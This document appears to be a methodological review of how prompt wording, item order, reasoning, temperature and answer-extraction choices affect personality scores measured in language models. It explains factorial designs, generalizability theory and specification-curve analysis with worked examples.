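Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, a Google model without instruction training, while instruction-trained versions of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. GPT-3.5 Turbo also received the top rating, although Gupta and colleagues had called ChatGPT's questionnaire scores unreliable.

These findings are compatible, because alpha does not fall when a prompt shifts all of a trait's items together. Suppose a model answers 4 to all ten agreeableness items under half of the prompts and 2 under the other half. Each item then has a variance of 1, and the total score, which is either 40 or 20, has a variance of 100. Alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/100) = 1, its maximum, although the trait's average item score differs by two points between the two halves.

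This design's 50 short biographies were meant to create differences between simulated respondents, and alpha counts those differences as signal. Gupta and colleagues object that this resembles asking one person to play many characters and then treating the answers as a sample of people. The design also could not detect effects of item order, because it presented items to the model one at a time.

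### Item order, paraphrases and conversation history

Tosato and colleagues ran a much larger set of checks, called PERSIST, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They collected more than two million responses to the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They tried 250 random item orders, 100 paraphrases of each item, several personas, reasoning on and off, and questions asked with and without the earlier conversation.

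The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 25, but its methods section gives 29. The main experiments used 23. Two DeepSeek models, which the methods section assigns to the reasoning experiment, bring the total to 25, and two GPT-OSS and two Claude models bring it to 29. The abstract's count probably dates from before the last four were added.

Larger models' answers to the same item varied less across runs, but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Only one of the 23 models in the main experiments, Llama 3.1 405B, is that large. Larger models also gave more extreme scores, and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary, which may explain part of their apparent stability.

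A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small. An item has that standard deviation if the model answers "4" in nine orders out of ten and "5" in the tenth. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the items shift together. If ten items shift independently, the standard deviation of their mean is 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. If they all shift together, it remains 0.3, which could easily reverse a small difference between two models.

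In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the items in the original order, in one fixed shuffle and in 100 random shuffles. Mean extraversion was 4.11, 4.07 and 3.94 respectively, and they found no significant difference on any trait. A difference in method helps to reconcile this result with PERSIST. Huang and colleagues compared averages of many answers, whereas PERSIST followed single items, whose movements can cancel out in an average. A study that shows several items in one conversation should use a new order for each run, since shuffling adds almost no work when the runs are already repeated.

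Paraphrasing added little to the effect of shuffling in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but raised variability significantly in the four larger ones. Other parts of the prompt may matter more in small models. Schwager and colleagues found that task instructions and option symbols changed answers more than paraphrases did in most of their 13 small models. Self-description may also be unusually sensitive to rewording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which concerns values rather than personality, tried five prompts for each of several tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was 9.3% of the mean for a questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. Paraphrases take more work than shuffles because someone must check their meaning, but the evidence from larger models suggests they are worth the effort.

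Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation sharply increased variability in the 19 smaller models and reduced it in the four larger ones. A comparison between a small and a large model may therefore depend on whether each item is sent in a separate request, so researchers should test both arrangements.

Tosato and colleagues also found that adapting the items to language models left variability about the same, so the human content of the questions does not explain the instability. The teacher and Buddhist monk personas produced steadier answers than the default assistant, while the persona with schizophrenia produced less steady ones. According to the abstract, misaligned personas were more variable, but the increase for the antisocial persona was not significant.

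### Reasoning before the answer

In PERSIST, reasoning tended to make models' answers vary more. The standard deviation rose with the amount of reasoning in the GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without it in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude comparisons. PERSIST used a temperature of 0.6 on both sides of these comparisons, so temperature differences cannot explain the result. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence than the others because it compares two separately trained models, V3 and R1.

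At the same time, most GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more confident in each individual answer. Both results can hold because the variance of an answer has two parts:

variance of the answer = average variance within a line of reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning

Suppose a model without reasoning answers "4" with probability 0.8 and "5" with probability 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. With reasoning, half of its runs reach an argument that leads almost certainly to "3" and half reach one that leads almost certainly to "5". The standard deviation across runs is now about 1, even though each run's reasoning nearly determines its answer. A researcher who reads token probabilities after only one run's reasoning would miss this variation, so measuring a reasoning model requires many complete runs.

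### Temperature

*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) measured the effect of temperature on trait scores in six small models. Each model took a 60-item inventory at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with one answer per item at each temperature. With the models pooled, neuroticism fell as temperature rose (r = −0.59) and extraversion increased (r = 0.50). The other three traits showed no significant trend.

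They compare this pattern with links between personality and creativity in people. A simpler possible explanation is that a higher temperature flattens the probabilities of the five options, which pulls the average answer towards the midpoint of 3 without changing the underlying preferences. Suppose a model gives the answers "1" to "5" probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.70 and 0.20. The mean is 4.05 at temperature 1 and 3.75 at temperature 2. This could explain the falling neuroticism scores only if they started above 3, so it may not be the full explanation.

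Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou note that answers were fairly steady at temperatures between 0 and 0.5 and became unstable only above 0.5. *Knowing But Not Doing* found no significant effect of temperature on its value measures. For most comparisons, then, testing a wide range of temperatures is a poor use of a limited budget.

### The extraction method

Changing how a researcher obtains the answer can have larger effects. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* compares self-report questionnaires, open-ended answers scored by another model, and a score based on internal activations. The activation method works in four steps for each trait:

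1. The model answers open questions under an instruction to show the trait, an instruction to avoid it, and a neutral instruction.
2. A judge model scores the trait-showing and trait-avoiding answers from 0 to 100, which gives two anchors, s₊ and s₋.
3. The researcher averages the model's activations under each instruction, giving h₊, h₋ and h₀, and computes how far the neutral average lies along the line from h₋ to h₊. With v = h₊ − h₋, this position is c = (h₀ − h₋)·v / (v·v), limited to the range from 0 to 1.
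4. The trait score is s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋).

If the anchors are 10 and 90 and the neutral average lies halfway along the line, the score is 50. The study repeated each method with ten sets of questions. The table shows extraversion on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across the ten sets.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item self-report | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 75.0 ± 11.2 |
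| 120-item self-report | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 70.8 ± 14.9 |
| Open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 37.0 ± 24.9 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

The activation scores were the most stable for every trait and model. But which model scores as the most extraverted depends on the method. Mistral scores highest on the 50-item questionnaire and the activations, Llama on the 120-item questionnaire, and Qwen on the open-ended answers.

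Stability does not show which ranking is right, because a stable method can still be biased. The expected squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias. If a model's true extraversion were 60, a method that gave 43 ± 2.5 would have an expected squared error of 17² + 2.5², or about 295. A method that gave 59 ± 15 would have 1² + 15², or 226, so the less stable method would be closer to the true score on average.

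The activation method may be biased. Its anchors depend on the judge and on how well the model acts out instructions, which may differ from how it behaves without them. The method also ignores any part of the neutral activations that lies off the line between the two extremes. The study acknowledges both problems and claims only to reduce variation across prompts, not to measure absolute levels accurately. Self-reports have a similar problem. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias outweighs trait differences between models on a standard inventory, and a bias can be very stable. Evidence that the activation method is valid would have to come from outside it, for example from whether its scores predict how the models behave in conversations.

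The activation method needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply it to most commercial systems. When researchers can use both extraction methods, adding the second takes substantial resources but is informative.

### Combined choices and differences between models

Most of these studies changed one choice while holding the others fixed, or averaged over the others, so they can't show whether the effect of one choice depends on another. Gupta and colleagues' scores show how strong that dependence can be. The table gives extraversion scores for two of their models under all six prompts, with the difference d between the two models.

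| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.23 | 0.34 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 4.02 | 4.17 | −0.15 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 2.93 | 0.29 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.72 | 3.31 | 0.41 |
| Number only | 2.47 | 4.09 | −1.62 |
| Number only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.63 | −0.03 |

Reversing the scale lowered ChatGPT's score by 0.55 with lettered options, raised it by 0.50 with numbered options and raised it by 1.13 when the prompt asked only for a number. A researcher who tested the reversal with one prompt could have reported any of these as the effect of scale direction. ChatGPT also scored as more extraverted than the other model under three prompts and less extraverted under the other three. Testing ChatGPT alone could not have revealed this, because d depends on how both models respond to the same change.

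The spread across prompts can be larger than the differences between models. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the mean agreeableness scores of four models lay between 4.07 and 4.30, a range of 0.23, while each model's standard deviation across settings was between 0.38 and 0.81. This makes any ranking based on one setting look unreliable, but the spread would matter less if all four models' scores rose and fell together. Means and standard deviations for separate models cannot show whether they did, so researchers need to compute d between models within each setting.

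Differences between models can also be very small compared with other sources of variation. *Stable Personas* assigned roles to the models and did not measure their default traits. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% of the variation in self-reported scores, while differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions accounted for 6.8%.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of cultural values, computes one standard deviation for each question across ten repeated runs, one across 30 prompts, and one across the models' mean answers. If the standard deviation is larger across prompts than across models, a comparison of models based on a single prompt deserves little trust. The study leaves the standard deviation across runs undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that constant refusal is not counted as perfect stability. The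 30 prompts combine three tones with ten persona wordings, but a single standard deviation across all of them cannot show whether the tone, the wording or a particular pairing of the two changed the answers.

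## Crossing the choices and dividing up the variation

Researchers cross the choices by running every combination of options. This lets them test whether the effect of one choice depends on the others, as the effect of scale direction did for ChatGPT.

### A small example

Suppose a study compares models A and B on emotional stability, using two wordings of the items, two option orders and two extraction methods. A full factorial design tests both models under every combination of these choices, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The table gives invented values of d, each averaged over enough runs to make sampling noise negligible.

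| Option order | Extraction method | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Generated text | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Normal | Token probabilities | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Reversed | Generated text | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reversed | Token probabilities | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The eight values of d have a mean of 0.30. They average 0.50 in the normal order and 0.10 in the reversed order, so reversing the options lowers d by 0.40. Reading probabilities instead of text lowers it by 0.20, and switching to the second wording lowers it by 0.10. In a balanced design, a choice with two options adds the square of half its effect to the variance of d. These three choices add 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, which together make up the whole variance of 0.0525. Option order therefore accounts for 76% of the variance, extraction method for 19% and wording for 5%.

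A researcher who varied only the wording, and kept to text answers in the normal order, would have found 0.65 and 0.55 and called the difference robust.

The three effects in this example add up. Reversing the options lowers the score by 0.40 whatever the wording or extraction method. Real choices often interact, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which concerns programming rather than personality, crosses three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, for 27 conditions. It measures the three-way interaction by adding the separate effects to the baseline and subtracting the total from the actual result. The remainder also includes any interaction between just two of the choices, so a nonzero remainder shows that the effects don't add up, but not which combination is responsible.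 A full factorial design provides the data to separate two-way from three-way interactions.

### Running fewer combinations

Full factorials soon require a large number of runs. A fractional factorial design runs only a subset of the combinations, chosen so that the options stay balanced. In the example, let +1 stand for the normal order, generated text and wording 1, and −1 for their alternatives. The fraction contains the four specifications whose codes multiply to +1, with d values of 0.65, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. These four give the same mean (0.30) and the same effect of order (0.40) as all eight.

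The saving depends on the assumption that wording and extraction method do not interact. In these four specifications, the order is normal exactly when the codes for wording and extraction method match. If order had no effect but d were 0.40 higher whenever those two codes matched, the four results would show the same apparent order effect of 0.40. Statisticians call this aliasing, and no analysis of the four results can separate the two effects.

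Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations reduces aliasing. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how small language models are built, tests five on-off switches in 16 of their 32 combinations. Its design separates all single-switch effects and pairwise interactions from one another, mixing them only with interactions among three or more switches. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, describes a case that tests seven two-option choices in 16 runs instead of 128. With 128 possible effects and only 16 results, each estimate is a sum of eight effects. A researcher can read it as the effect of one choice only if the other seven are negligible.

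Researchers can instead list every reasonable specification and draw some at random. The average d in the draw is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole list, whatever interactions exist. Random sampling also works for lists like the 1,512 specifications counted earlier, which include choices with three options and settings that matter only under one extraction method. A standard two-option fraction does not fit such a list, and its number of runs must be a power of two. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) develops a related approach, in which the researcher sets how often each treatment appears and chance determines the combinations.

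The table compares the number of calls needed for a study with seven two-option choices, two models, 50 items sent in separate requests and five runs of generated text. Each specification takes 2 × 50 × 5 = 500 calls.

| Design | Specifications | Calls | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 128 | 64,000 | every effect and interaction |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | 8,000 | the effect of each choice, if the interactions mixed with it are small |
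| Random sample | 40 | 20,000 | the average d and its spread |

Statistical modelling can further reduce the number of model queries needed. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) pooled information across prompts and questions to estimate how benchmark scores vary over 100 prompt templates, using only as many queries as two ordinary evaluations. A personality inventory with ten items per trait offers much less information to pool than a benchmark with thousands of questions, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

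With three or four choices of two options each, a full factorial design is feasible and easy to interpret. With more, a random sample of the combinations is usually the safer way to reduce the number of runs, because nobody yet knows which interactions are small in trait scores. Both models should run under the same specifications, whatever the design.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

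The reason for this pairing appears when the score is split into parts. Write Y for the trait score of model m under specification s in one run:

Y = μ + α_m + β_s + γ_ms + ε

Here μ is the overall mean and α_m is the model's usual distance from it. The term β_s is a shift that the specification causes in all models, γ_ms is the additional shift in this particular model, and ε is noise between runs. The γ terms make up the model-by-specification interaction. Subtracting B's score from A's under the same specification gives

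d(s) = (α_A − α_B) + (γ_As − γ_Bs) + noise

The shared shift β_s has dropped out and does no harm to a comparison, while the interaction stays in and can reverse the ranking.

The old scores from Gupta and colleagues include one format change that shifted two models by similar amounts and another that shifted them in opposite directions. Going from lettered to numbered options lowered extraversion by 1.35 points for ChatGPT and 1.30 for Llama 2 70B, so d hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.29. Going from numbered options to a bare request for a number lowered ChatGPT's score by only 0.75 but raised Llama 2 70B's by 1.16, and d fell to −1.62.

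Newer models also show interactions. Shao and colleagues found that switching between English and Chinese changed the shape of a model's profile instead of moving all its scores by the same amount. GPT-5.4 changed least, and both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more. Part of this interaction may be a real difference between languages, because the battery covers moral attitudes as well as the Big Five and translation may alter the questions.

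The clearest published division of the variance comes from a study of creative tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times with each of ten prompts.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
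|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The interaction share for the number of ideas is what remains after subtracting the other three shares. The prompt's share is almost nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, yet the interaction share is about the same for both. A large prompt effect is therefore weak evidence that a comparison between models depends on the prompt. The interaction was uneven across models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality under every prompt, while Grok 4.1 ranked first when told that it was the most creative person on the planet and as low as eleventh under other prompts. That prompt changes the task, and a trait study would exclude its equivalent, so 12% may be too high a guess for harmless rewordings.

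Some measures of robustness ignore the distinction. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* combines its three standard deviations into a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (standard deviation across runs + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation across models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. This probably overstates the problem for comparing models, because the standard deviation across prompts includes shifts that the models share. The friendly and combative tones pushed the models as a group in a common direction. The numerator is also deliberately cautious because it adds the two standard deviations, while independent deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5, not 0.7. For two models, dividing the standard deviation of d by the mean of d avoids counting shared shifts. In the invented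 example, this gives 0.23/0.30, or about 0.76.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns these ideas into a way of planning studies. It treats a score as one draw from all the scores a researcher could have obtained under acceptable conditions. The thing under study, here the model, is the object of measurement. The conditions that vary, such as wording or option order, are facets. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each facet and interaction. A decision study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

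The theory has separate error terms for rankings and for absolute scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines both for a study in which models rate patients. Relative error contains only interactions that involve the patient, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. Absolute error adds the effects that do not involve the patient, such as a prompt that makes all ratings harsher. In a trait study, the model takes the patient's place. With S specifications and N runs per model in total, the relative error variance is

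σ²(relative) = σ²(interaction)/S + σ²(residual)/N

and the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models, is

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(relative)]

For the originality scores above, the formula gives a G of 0.64 with one prompt and one run. Running the same prompt 100 times raises G to 0.77, but running ten prompts once each raises it to 0.95 with a tenth of the calls. For claims about an absolute level, such as that a model scores above 4, the coefficient must also include the shared prompt effect. With one prompt and 100 runs, this coefficient for absolute scores is only 0.46.

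For the average difference between two models, under specifications sampled at random, the variance is

Var(average d) = 2 × [σ²(interaction)/S + σ²(residual)/N]

The factor of 2 appears because both models contribute error. The formula assumes that their interaction terms are independent and equally variable. With only two models, a researcher can drop that assumption and use the observed variance of d.

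Suppose the interaction variance is 0.03 and the residual variance is 0.04. The interaction variance gives d a variance of 0.06 across specifications, close to its variance in the invented example.

| Specifications | Runs of each | Interaction part | Residual part | Standard error of average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
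| 100 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.04 |

A hundred runs of one prompt almost eliminate the residual part but leave the interaction part at 0.06. More runs would not reduce the interaction part, because only S divides it. A researcher who calculated the standard error from the repeated runs alone would report 0.03, but the standard error for a claim that goes beyond this one prompt is 0.25.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) found this pattern in models' stated preferences, which are not personality traits. The study measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five instruments with five repeats each. It found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. The generalizability coefficient was 0.35. Doubling the number of repeats would raise it to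 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.52. By the same formula, unlimited repeats of the five instruments would raise it only to about 0.42.

These figures probably overstate what rewording would do to a trait score, because Hung's instruments, which range from forced choices to exchange rates, differ far more than two wordings of an item do. The estimate also comes from five models, since three others, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. But the coefficient varied between outcomes, at 0.89 for human oversight and zero for four others, which suggests that trait studies should estimate the components separately for each trait.

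Coefficients based on only a few models are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for safety tests of five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. For a study of two models, such a coefficient is close to meaningless, and it is better to report the variance of d.

### Choices that average out

Dividing by the number of specifications makes sense only for choices that a researcher can treat as samples from a larger set. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this distinction for studies that use models to label or grade text. Items and prompt wordings count as random because the researcher wants to generalize to all the items and wordings that could have been drawn. Temperature and the choice of model count as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately. Averaging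 over more items and wordings reduces the error they contribute. The effect of a fixed choice shrinks only if the study averages over several of its settings. Otherwise, the study should report that effect next to the main result as a sensitivity.

In the invented example, the two wordings are only two of many possible ones, so adding more would make the average more precise. The two option orders are the only ones that keep the scale in sequence. Averaging over both is sensible because it balances any preference for the top of the list, but the report should still give the average for each order, 0.50 and 0.10, next to the mean of 0.30. Separate averages matter even more for extraction method (0.40 for text and 0.20 for probabilities), because the two methods may not be equally valid.

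Messing also shows that results from a single setup can be misleadingly precise. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, 95% intervals from one grading model and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because adding data narrowed the interval around that one setup's average, which can differ from the target.

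A modest amount of crossing brought most of the benefit. On a safety benchmark, three prompts and three grading models without repeats cut the standard error by 49%, using nine times the resources of a single setup. The full factorial, with five prompts and eight repeats, used 120 times the resources and reduced the error by only another 5%. Messing therefore recommends a small crossed pilot to find where the variance lies. Each study needs its own pilot because each source's share of the variance differs greatly between tasks. On the safety benchmark, disagreement between grading models dominated, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. A personality questionnaire with numerical answers has no grading model and therefore lacks that source of variance.

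### Prompt artifacts in 13 small models

Schwager and colleagues ran the largest fully crossed design on personality items. They tested 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. Each model played five personas from a public dataset. One was a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances. For each persona and item, they used 625 prompts that varied the persona description, the task instruction, the item wording and the option symbols (numerals, letters or the labels x1 to x5), for a total of 3,125 prompts per item.

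They used the 1-Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities of the five answers under different prompts. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities. If one prompt gives the answers "1", "2" and "3" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives those same probabilities to "2", "3" and "4", the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 1, a full step on the scale. The means also differ by 1. But if one model always answers "3" and another answers "1" and "5" equally often, the distance is 2 even though the means are identical.

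On the Big Five Inventory, responses to two prompts with the same intended meaning differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. The largest Qwen and Ministral models, at 14 billion parameters, still averaged 0.58 and 0.59.

To divide up the variation, Schwager and colleagues summed the squared distances between all pairs of the 3,125 cells, and then did the same within groups of cells that shared an option. The reduction is the share R² that a component explains. If cells with the same instruction are much closer together than cells in general, the instruction explains a lot. The artifact share is then

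artifact share = (sum of R² for the four prompt components) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

Suppose the instruction explains 20% of the variation, option symbols 15%, item wording 5%, persona wording 2% and the persona itself 18%. The artifact share is 42/60, or 70%. The remaining 40% does not enter the formula. It comes from interactions between the components, since the researchers read exact probabilities and had no sampling noise.

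The artifact share was above 50% for most models and most Big Five items. It fell as models grew, but stayed above 50% for some items even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models. Some components hardly affected the smallest Llama model, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process them rather than as robustness.

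These shares do not measure how reliable a comparison between models is. The signal in the denominator is the difference between five personas within one model, and it would be larger if the personas differed more in personality. A persona's taste for yoga, for example, is weak evidence of how narcissistic it is. In *Stable Personas*, where the questionnaire measured the same symptoms that defined the roles, the role explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the prompt design 0.5%. The artifact share also counts shifts that would be the same in every model and would cancel in d. The study does give indirect evidence of shifts that would not cancel, because the two most influential components affected model families differently: Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to option symbols. The order of a Qwen model and a Llama model would probably reverse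 under some of the 625 prompts, but the paper does not report differences between models for each prompt.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change of form altered the ranking of models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in 63% of cases, and that such changes also affected Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But many of the changes were typos and stray characters, which a careful trait study would not include. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about one percentage point or less, although GPT-5's fell by almost six.

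### Whether token probabilities exaggerate the problem

Reading answers from token probabilities may create some of this sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored seven models on benchmarks under 12 prompt templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, the rankings of four open models on a science test correlated at an average of only 0.30 between templates. When another model read the full text answers and judged whether they were correct, the average correlation rose to 0.92. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from misreading answers that the models had phrased unexpectedly.

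Messing's data contain a similar case. One prompt for a multiple-choice benchmark left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran past the length limit. After Messing excluded that prompt, the prompt terms explained 2.7% of the variance. Keeping it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

The objection applies only partly to personality items. They have no correct answer for a judge to recognise in different phrasings, and a change from "4" to "3" remains a change however carefully someone reads it. In the results from Schwager and colleagues, most models gave roughly 10% to 15% of the probability to words other than the five options, which leaves room for misreading. Qwen3-8B gave them only about 0.1%, so text sampled from it at temperature 1 would show nearly the same distribution of answers as its option probabilities. Its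 average distance between prompts was still 0.63 steps, above that of several models that gave far more probability to other words.

That rules out misreading as the whole explanation, at least for small models with reasoning switched off. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold with generated text. Crossing the extraction method with the other choices can answer that question for a given pair of models. If token probabilities exaggerate sensitivity, d should vary less across prompts when the researcher reads generated text. In the invented example, reading the text raises the estimated difference but makes it no more stable, since d covers a range of 0.50 under both methods.

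## Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Dividing up the variance of d shows which choices affected it, but the researcher still has to decide what the whole list of values implies about models A and B. Multiverse analysis and specification curve analysis are closely related ways to do this. Researchers first used both to re-examine published findings about people.

### Two published findings, re-examined

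*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis using a study of fertility and religion by Durante and colleagues, who had reported that single women in the fertile phase of their cycle were less religious than other single women, while women in relationships showed the opposite pattern. They found this in two samples, of 275 and 502 women, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.004.

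Those p-values depended on five choices in preparing the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen et al. took alternatives from the same group's other papers where they could and removed contradictory combinations. They repeated the analysis on 120 versions of the first dataset and 210 versions of the second. The pattern was significant in 7 of the 120 (6%) and 88 of the 210 (42%). If fertility had no effect, about 6 of the 120 would still be significant on average at the 5% threshold.

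In the second sample, the results depended heavily on how women with an ambiguous answer to the relationship question were classified. When they were counted as being in relationships, the pattern was rarely significant. Steegen et al. suggested a more precise question, which would have removed this choice and left 40 and 70 combinations. A trait study can use a multiverse in the same way. If d depends mainly on the direction of the scale, the researcher may gain more from a better answer format than from more runs.

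Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the second method in a 2015 working paper, later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). They added a standard plot and a significance test. One of their examples was a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take fewer precautions. In the working paper, they identified five main decisions in the analysis, including which storms to exclude as outliers and how to measure the femininity of a name. Combining the options gave 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. It had the predicted sign in 1,704 specifications but was statistically significant in only 37.

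Critics of the original study had published four letters arguing for different analyses of its data. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that many more such letters were possible, because nearly 1,700 specifications make the effect go away and only 37 support it.

### Describing a spread and testing a hypothesis

A researcher can use a set of estimates to describe how much the result depends on the choices. A hypothesis test can also assess whether a set like this could have arisen if there were no effect in any specification.

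Steegen et al. kept their analysis descriptive. They suggested averaging the p-values as a first step towards a summary, but gave no single number for the strength of the evidence and no threshold above which a finding counts as robust.

Simonsohn and colleagues also tested these results by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and running all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the real count of 37 was 425/500 = 0.85. The median estimate of 1.63 extra deaths had a p-value of 0.46. Even the count of 1,704 estimates with the predicted sign, 98.6% of the total, had a p-value of 0.16.

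The joint test can work even when the individual analyses are flawed. In a simulation, Simonsohn and colleagues generated data in which none of five predictors had an effect, then analysed that data with a regression whose assumptions it violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, because it compared the original results with results from resampled data that had the same flaw.

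A joint test can be significant even when a finding is not robust. Suppose d is 0.8 in half of the specifications and −0.2 in the other half. The median is 0.3, and with enough data the test will reject the hypothesis of no difference in any specification, even though the ranking of the models depends on the specification. Conversely, if every specification gives a d close to 0.3 but the questionnaire has only a few items, the test may still not be significant.

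### When each specification needs new data

Both original examples used existing data, the women's answers and the storm records, so only the analysis could vary. In a study of language models, most of the choices are made before the data are collected. A reversed scale or a new system prompt requires new answers, so each specification produces its own dataset.

Methodologists have recognised this kind of variation. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, includes data collection among the stages at which researchers make discretionary choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a method that Harder proposed in 2020, which compares real datasets from studies that collected their data in different ways. A prompt multiverse makes the same kind of comparison, but one team can produce all the datasets.

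Collecting new data for each specification adds noise to the curve, because each d then has its own sampling error, which spreads the values out. When all specifications reuse one dataset, they share most of their sampling error, which tends to shift them together. Suppose the true d is 0.30 under all 1,000 specifications and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. The estimates will run from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, and about 23 will put model B ahead, even though the choice of specification has no effect on the true d. A researcher should therefore run each specification often enough to make this noise small, or estimate the noise from the repeated runs and subtract its variance from the variance of d across specifications.

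Some choices in a trait study can be varied without collecting new answers, as in the original examples of multiverse analysis. For instance, a researcher comparing two models can analyze the same answers twice, first skipping each refused item only for the model that refused it, then dropping it for both models.

Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting the combinations that fail, which published papers usually leave out. In their field, the failures are mostly statistical models that do not converge. In a trait study, the equivalent is a prompt under which one language model refuses to answer most of the items. If the researcher drops such prompts without saying so, the curve covers only the conditions under which both models answer most items, and readers can't tell how much is missing.

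### Building the curve

For two models and one trait, the procedure has six steps.

1. List the reasonable specifications, or draw a random sample from the list.
2. Run both models under each specification and compute d.
3. Sort the values of d and plot them from lowest to highest.
4. Below each point, mark the options that produced it.
5. Compute the median of d and the share of values with the more common sign.
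6. Generate many curves under the assumption that the models do not differ, and count how many are at least as extreme as the real one.

The first five steps describe the results, and the sixth tests a hypothesis.

In the invented example, the upper part of the plot shows the eight specifications as points that rise in a straight line from −0.05 to 0.65. The median is 0.30, and seven of the eight points lie above zero. The table lists the values in order, with the marks that would appear below each point.

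| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
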